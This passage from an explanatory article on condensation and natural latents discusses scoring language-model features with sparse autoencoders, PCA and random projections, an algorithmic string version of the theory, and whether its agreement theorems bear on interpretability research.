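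Natural latents over pairs of tokens therefore capture all the shared structure here. Tokens 1 and 2 give (G, P), tokens 3 and 4 give (G, Q), and a pair with one token from each speaker gives G. Condensation also involves combining these results into a single system and checking that they fit together without repetition.

The example also shows why a weak natural latent isn't enough to build a good condensation. If (G, P, Q) goes at the top and the raw tokens go below it, a question about one token takes 4 bits instead of 3. Putting only G at the top fixes that, but a question about tokens 1 and 2 then takes 5 bits instead of 4, because both raw tokens contain P.

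### One latent or a whole system

Natural latents are easier to use than condensation for checking whether one particular concept will translate. Alice can choose two parts of the world that she and Bob both make predictions about, and check her latent against those parts even if she and Bob disagree about everything else. With ten observables, she would check one mediation error and ten redundancy errors, whereas a full check of a condensation covers 1,023 possible questions and needs a latent variable model for all ten observables.

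That extra work is useful when concepts are nested, as the topic and the languages are. Condensation also keeps information that belongs to only one observable, such as the choice between cat and dog, in the bottom latents. In *Condensation*, Demski says he believes natural latents exclude this information. In the drawings, condensation would assign the green lines to both pictures and each set of purple lines to its own picture. Leaving out the purple lines is probably an advantage for Wentworth and Lorell's purpose, since Alice and Bob can share a concept without sharing every detail of what they see.

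### Are the concepts objective?

According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory is too objective because it suggests that there is one universally correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat prefers to think of concepts as intersubjective, meaning that agents can share them without there being a single correct set. Demski replies that this preference doesn't show up in the mathematics of condensation, which gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latents, up to isomorphism (apart from differences in encoding).

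Demski's reply is stronger for perfect condensations than for cases like the random walk, where the choice of cuts is arbitrary. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat uses "objectivity" to mean approximate uniqueness, and he considers looser matches between sets of latents worth having. This seems compatible with his reported view.

According to Demski's *Condensation and relevance* (2026), both theories also assume that agents agree on a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and derive shared abstract concepts from them. He adds that the agents need only agree that these variables exist, although the theorems also assume a shared joint distribution.

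The choice of variables can change which concepts condensation finds. If we treat each speaker's two words as a single observable, the topic is still shared, and it is now a strong natural latent over the two observables. But each speaker's language is private to one observable, so condensation puts it in the same notebook as that speaker's word choices and doesn't mark it as a separate concept. Two agents who both use this grouping would agree on the resulting library, even though two agents who both treat each word as an observable would agree that each speaker's language is a separate concept. Neither theory determines which choice of variables is correct.

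## Can condensation be applied to real data and neural networks?

In *Condensation*, Demski proposes two uses for the theory in interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. One is to treat a network's activations (the numbers its units pass to one another) as observables and condense them into latents that a person can understand. The other is to build new machine-learning models whose structure resembles a condensation, in the hope that they will be easier to interpret. A commenter suggests a third use in the memory systems of AI agents, some of which already store documents with tags or summaries, rather like the shelf of notebooks.

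All these uses are limited because Eisenstat's paper gives no algorithm for finding a good condensation. It defines a score for an existing library. Nobody can try every library, because even fifty observables have about a quadrillion possible scopes. In practice, some other method has to propose the latents, and the score can then rank the proposals.

### Scoring features from a language model

Kirchner tried this in April 2026 in his newsletter, *On Brains, Minds, And Their Possible Uses*. As far as he knew, nobody had computed the score before.

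Kirchner began by training a small language model on the three tokens about animals or tools. A model of this type keeps a list of numbers at each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and updates. He found a weighted sum of these numbers that gave the topic with 100% accuracy. The network had learned the right latent, but he still had to decide on its scope.

Kirchner set each latent's scope to the tokens with which it has mutual information. This gives the topic a scope of {1,2,3}, where the score gap is zero. Another option is to delete the topic from the network and see which predictions get worse. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so it can't use the topic until it has read token 1, and the deletion harms only the predictions of tokens 2 and 3. That suggests a scope of {2,3}, which wastes a bit on any question that combines token 1 with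 another token.

He admits he chose this rule because it worked on the small example. The rule would miss some relationships. In the XOR example, X_1 helps determine X_3 but has no mutual information with it, so the rule would never place X_1 at {1,3}.

For larger tests, Kirchner ran 50,000 short windows of text through a language model and recorded the residual stream, a list of numbers, at the last token, when the model had read the whole window. He then extracted features, which are directions in the space of these numbers, in three ways. The first was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any input. The second was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the numbers vary most. The third was random projections, which use arbitrary directions and served as a control.

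Next he turned each feature into a yes/no latent by choosing a threshold, so that it was "on" in, for example, the 15% of windows where it was strongest. He used mutual information to assign each latent a scope and kept only the few most informative latents. He also stored every raw token at its own scope, so that the rebuilding rule always held. He then compared the score with that of the raw tokens alone. He tried a range of thresholds for each method and reported that method's best result.

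A simple calculation shows when a feature F improves the score. If F is the only feature, a reader who asks about every token has to read an extra H(F) bits. In return, each raw token in F's scope takes fewer bits, because the reader already knows F:

bits saved = the sum of I(F; X_i) over all i in the scope of F, minus H(F)

The topic has 1 bit of entropy and shares 1 bit with each of three tokens, so it saves 2 bits, while a feature that concerns only one token saves nothing.

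### Where sparse autoencoders won and lost

Kirchner first used artificial data, for which he knew the ideal library. He generated eight tokens from seven hidden yes/no flags. One flag affected all eight tokens, two each affected half of the tokens, and four each affected one adjacent pair. Every flag was on 15% of the time. He mixed the flags and added noise, so each method had to separate them. The SAE got 86% of the way from the raw tokens' score to the ideal score, while PCA and random projections fell well short. The SAE scored best with a threshold of 15%, which matches the flags' true rate.

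He then used eight-word openings from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The SAE again beat PCA, which beat random projections, though by smaller margins. This order held for both a small four-layer model and GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. The SAE's top feature was on for "once upon a time there was a", so it carried information about all eight words. PCA's top feature showed only whether the last word was a function word, such as "the" or "to".

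To check whether the features were meaningful, Kirchner had a language model look at examples of each one, write a one-line explanation and use it to predict new examples. Its average accuracy for the top eight features was 62% for the SAE and 55% for PCA, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the SAE's advantage on this check came from one feature, for the phrase "once upon a time", which scored 95%. The SAE's other seven features averaged only about 57%.

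PCA clearly won a third test. Each text consisted of five random words followed by a repeat of the first, so a model that detected the repeat should continue with the second word. GPT-2 small did so 75% of the time. The words came from a pool of 50, so tokens 1 and 6 shared about 5.6 bits of information.

Each method could use four yes/no features to describe this choice. The SAE's features picked out single words, such as "gym" or "pen", and each was on about 2% of the time. PCA's features split the pool more coarsely, and each was on about 20% of the time. Four single-word features together contain about 0.56 bits, because all four are usually off. Four independent features that are each on 20% of the time would contain about 2.9 bits. When Kirchner reduced the pool to eight words, PCA's lead shrank.

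This result depends on the limit of four features, since 49 single-word features would identify the word exactly. Kirchner replies that condensation calls for one latent at {1,6}, which the SAE has split into fifty, and he expects the score to penalise such splitting in general. But under Eisenstat's definition, everything with the same scope counts as one latent, and fifty single-word features together contain the same 5.6 bits as the 50-way choice. The penalty appears only if one limits the number of features or adds up their entropies separately (about 7.1 bits), neither of which is part of the theory.

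On random twelve-token windows of web text, every method came within about 0.1 bits of the raw tokens. The same happened in two tests that Kirchner designed to have nothing to find, one using templates with independently filled blanks and the other using two-digit addition, which GPT-2 can't do.

The failure on web text matters more, because most text is unlike a list of story openings. Kirchner thinks the method failed there because a random window has no structure tied to fixed positions, and he suggests using grammatical units such as noun phrases as the observables. That may help, but neighbouring words in English clearly depend on each other, so his few yes/no features probably missed some shared information.

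Kirchner concludes that the score measures how well a method's assumptions fit the data. SAEs do well when the shared concepts are rare yes/no flags, and badly when the shared concept is a choice among many options. The methods ranked in the same order whichever setting he varied, although the exact numbers changed. He suggests that researchers could use the score to choose a different method for each part of a network.

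However, he did not test the theory's central claim that two well-scoring representations agree. His comparison with raw tokens also does not show how far the libraries for real text were from ideal. A library can score better than raw tokens and still be too far from ideal for the objectivity theorem to give a useful bound. No follow-up experiment appears to have come out by late November 2026.

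### Condensing a single file

Kirchner could estimate probabilities from 50,000 windows, but often there is only one object to describe, such as a particular picture. Entropy doesn't help much here, because a file whose contents you already know has zero entropy, however complicated it is. Demski gives the example of a contest to compress a fixed copy of Wikipedia. If only the compressed file counted, a contestant could put the whole text in the decompression program and submit an empty file.

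The string version of condensation requires no probability distribution because it uses actual strings in place of random variables and length in place of entropy. The notebooks become latent strings, and a program uses them to rebuild the data.

Gillen describes a simple form of this in *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*. Each observable is a piece of content with a location, such as the colour of a pixel and its coordinates. A top program can look up strings in a list, and the program and strings together must produce the whole picture. To score a set of pixels, one deletes as many strings as possible while the program still gets those pixels right, even if it gets others wrong, then adds up the lengths of what remains.

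This leaves some room for cheating. For example, a librarian could make certain strings one bit longer so that their lengths carry a hidden message. Gillen therefore counts the information needed to track the strings' lengths as part of the top program.

His main example is a picture of two red squares on a black background. A good library has a string for the general idea of a red square, a string for the details of each square, and a top program that combines these into the picture. Suppose the top program takes 300 bits, the general string 100, and each square's own string 20. Answering a question about one whole square then takes 420 bits, and answering one about the whole picture takes 440. If each square's string repeated the general idea, the whole picture would take 540.

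Answering a question about a single red pixel also takes 420 bits, far more than describing its colour and position would take. As with the biased coin, the library works well only for large questions.

Gillen's next example, a random string in which 70% of the bits are 1, causes more problems. The natural library has a top string that records the 70% figure and a separate string for each bit. With 1,000 bits, the data has an entropy of about 881 bits. But no useful latent string can be shorter than one bit, so the separate strings take at least 1,000 bits and recording the 70% figure saves no space. The librarian could encode the bits in pairs, which lowers the total to about 905 bits, but then a reader who wants one bit has to fetch two. Demski makes the same point about a single flip of a biased coin, which takes a whole bit to record however predictable it is.

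Gillen attributes a fix to Eisenstat, in work that may be unfinished. The top string specifies a probability distribution over the other strings, and a string with probability p counts as log2(1/p) bits whatever its actual length. With probabilities of 0.7 for a 1 and 0.3 for a 0, a 1 counts as about 0.51 bits and a 0 as about 1.74, so 700 ones and 300 zeros come to 881 bits. This allows fractions of a bit again, though retrieving a single answer would still take a whole bit. Gillen finds this version cleaner but harder to use on examples, and he often does without it because most useful concepts take up more than one bit.

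The proof of agreement for strings covers only two arrangements of latents so far, though Gillen was fairly sure that a one-to-one match would hold in general. In later notes, he requires the program to work when given only some of the latent strings, as long as every string of wider scope than those given is included. The program must correctly print each observable whose latents are all present, and it must print the scopes of the latents so that a reader can tell which parts of the output to trust. The argument then follows the one for entropy, with the length of the shortest program in place of entropy. The usual rules for adding and subtracting entropies hold for program lengths only up to small logarithmic errors, so each merging step adds another error.

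A commenter on those notes saw a resemblance to parameter decomposition, a method that splits a network's weights into components and estimates which ones matter for each input. The network would correspond to the program, and its components to the latent strings. One difference is that a latent string's scope is fixed, whereas retraining a component can change which inputs it matters for.

### Computing cost and retrieval

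Condensation counts what a clerk fetches but not the computation needed to turn it into an answer. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, so a clerk with the rulebook needs no other notebook to answer that question, even though finding the answer would take an enormous amount of computation. Demski accepts this as a limitation and notes that many other models of rational thought share it.

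The same omission makes the agreement theorems less useful for interpretability. Suppose one network's latent is a scrambled copy of another's, made by a procedure that is quick to run but extremely slow to reverse. Each latent determines the other, so they count as a match under the theory. But someone who could read only the scrambled copy might be unable to recover the original in practice.

Demski also finds the rule of fetching every tagged notebook artificial. If we instead treated several questions as a single complicated question and used an instruction booklet to choose which notebooks to fetch, the best library would have a separate notebook for each complicated question, with no shared ideas.

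To avoid this, Demski suggests penalizing storage as well as retrieval. The librarian would compress everything into one volume if only storage were penalized, and would give each answer its own notebook if only retrieval were. Demski hopes that a useful theory of abstraction lies somewhere between these extremes.

The three-token example offers some support for this idea. There are seven possible questions, counting combinations, and storing a separate notebook for each would take 19 bits. The library with the topic at the top needs only 4 bits and is just as quick to use. In any perfect condensation, a guest who asks about everything makes the clerk fetch every notebook, so the total storage equals the joint entropy, which is the minimum. A perfect condensation therefore minimises both storage and lookup time. For data without one, such as the coin flips, nobody has worked out the best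 compromise between the two.

### Does the theory bear on real networks?

A commenter under Demski's review listed three common worries about interpretability. Different kinds of AI may not organise information in the same way. The structures may be too complicated for people to prove anything useful about. And an AI that has been made interpretable may not be able to compete with one that hasn't.

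Demski replied that condensation gives some evidence that different minds will organise information in similar ways, because it proves that they do under certain conditions. It also provides a framework for proving useful things about these structures. He sees some hope for competitiveness because the theory derives interpretability from a kind of usefulness.

The commenter wasn't fully persuaded. Their impression was that mathematical theories of AI alignment tend to be too general, rely on questionable assumptions that make the theorems easy to misread, and leave out something vital, such as the amount of computation required.

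Some of this criticism seems fair. The theorems show that good condensations agree, but not that training a network produces one. It is also unclear whether a network gains anything from making information easy to retrieve, since an ordinary network uses nearly all its weights on every input. Kirchner's experiment is relevant to the first point, but only for small models and short pieces of text.

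Later work on comparing networks has not filled this gap. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) measures whether two networks, or parts of networks, perform the same computation. Its method, tensor similarity, works on a special type of network and compares the weights without running data through the networks. It ignores differences that don't affect the output, such as the order of the units.

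In one experiment, *When Are Two Networks the Same?* trains a network to read digits and then teaches it to label any image with a black diamond in the corner as a 9. The network's outputs on normal images barely changed, but tensor similarity revealed the difference. The accompanying forum post of the same title mentions condensation once, in a closing remark that the method "seems perfect" for it. The experiments don't use latents with scopes or compute a condensation score.

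Tensor similarity would also need some adapting before it could test the agreement theorems. It is a form of cosine similarity, so it gives two components that differ only in sign a score of −1. Condensation would count them as a perfect match, because each determines the other.
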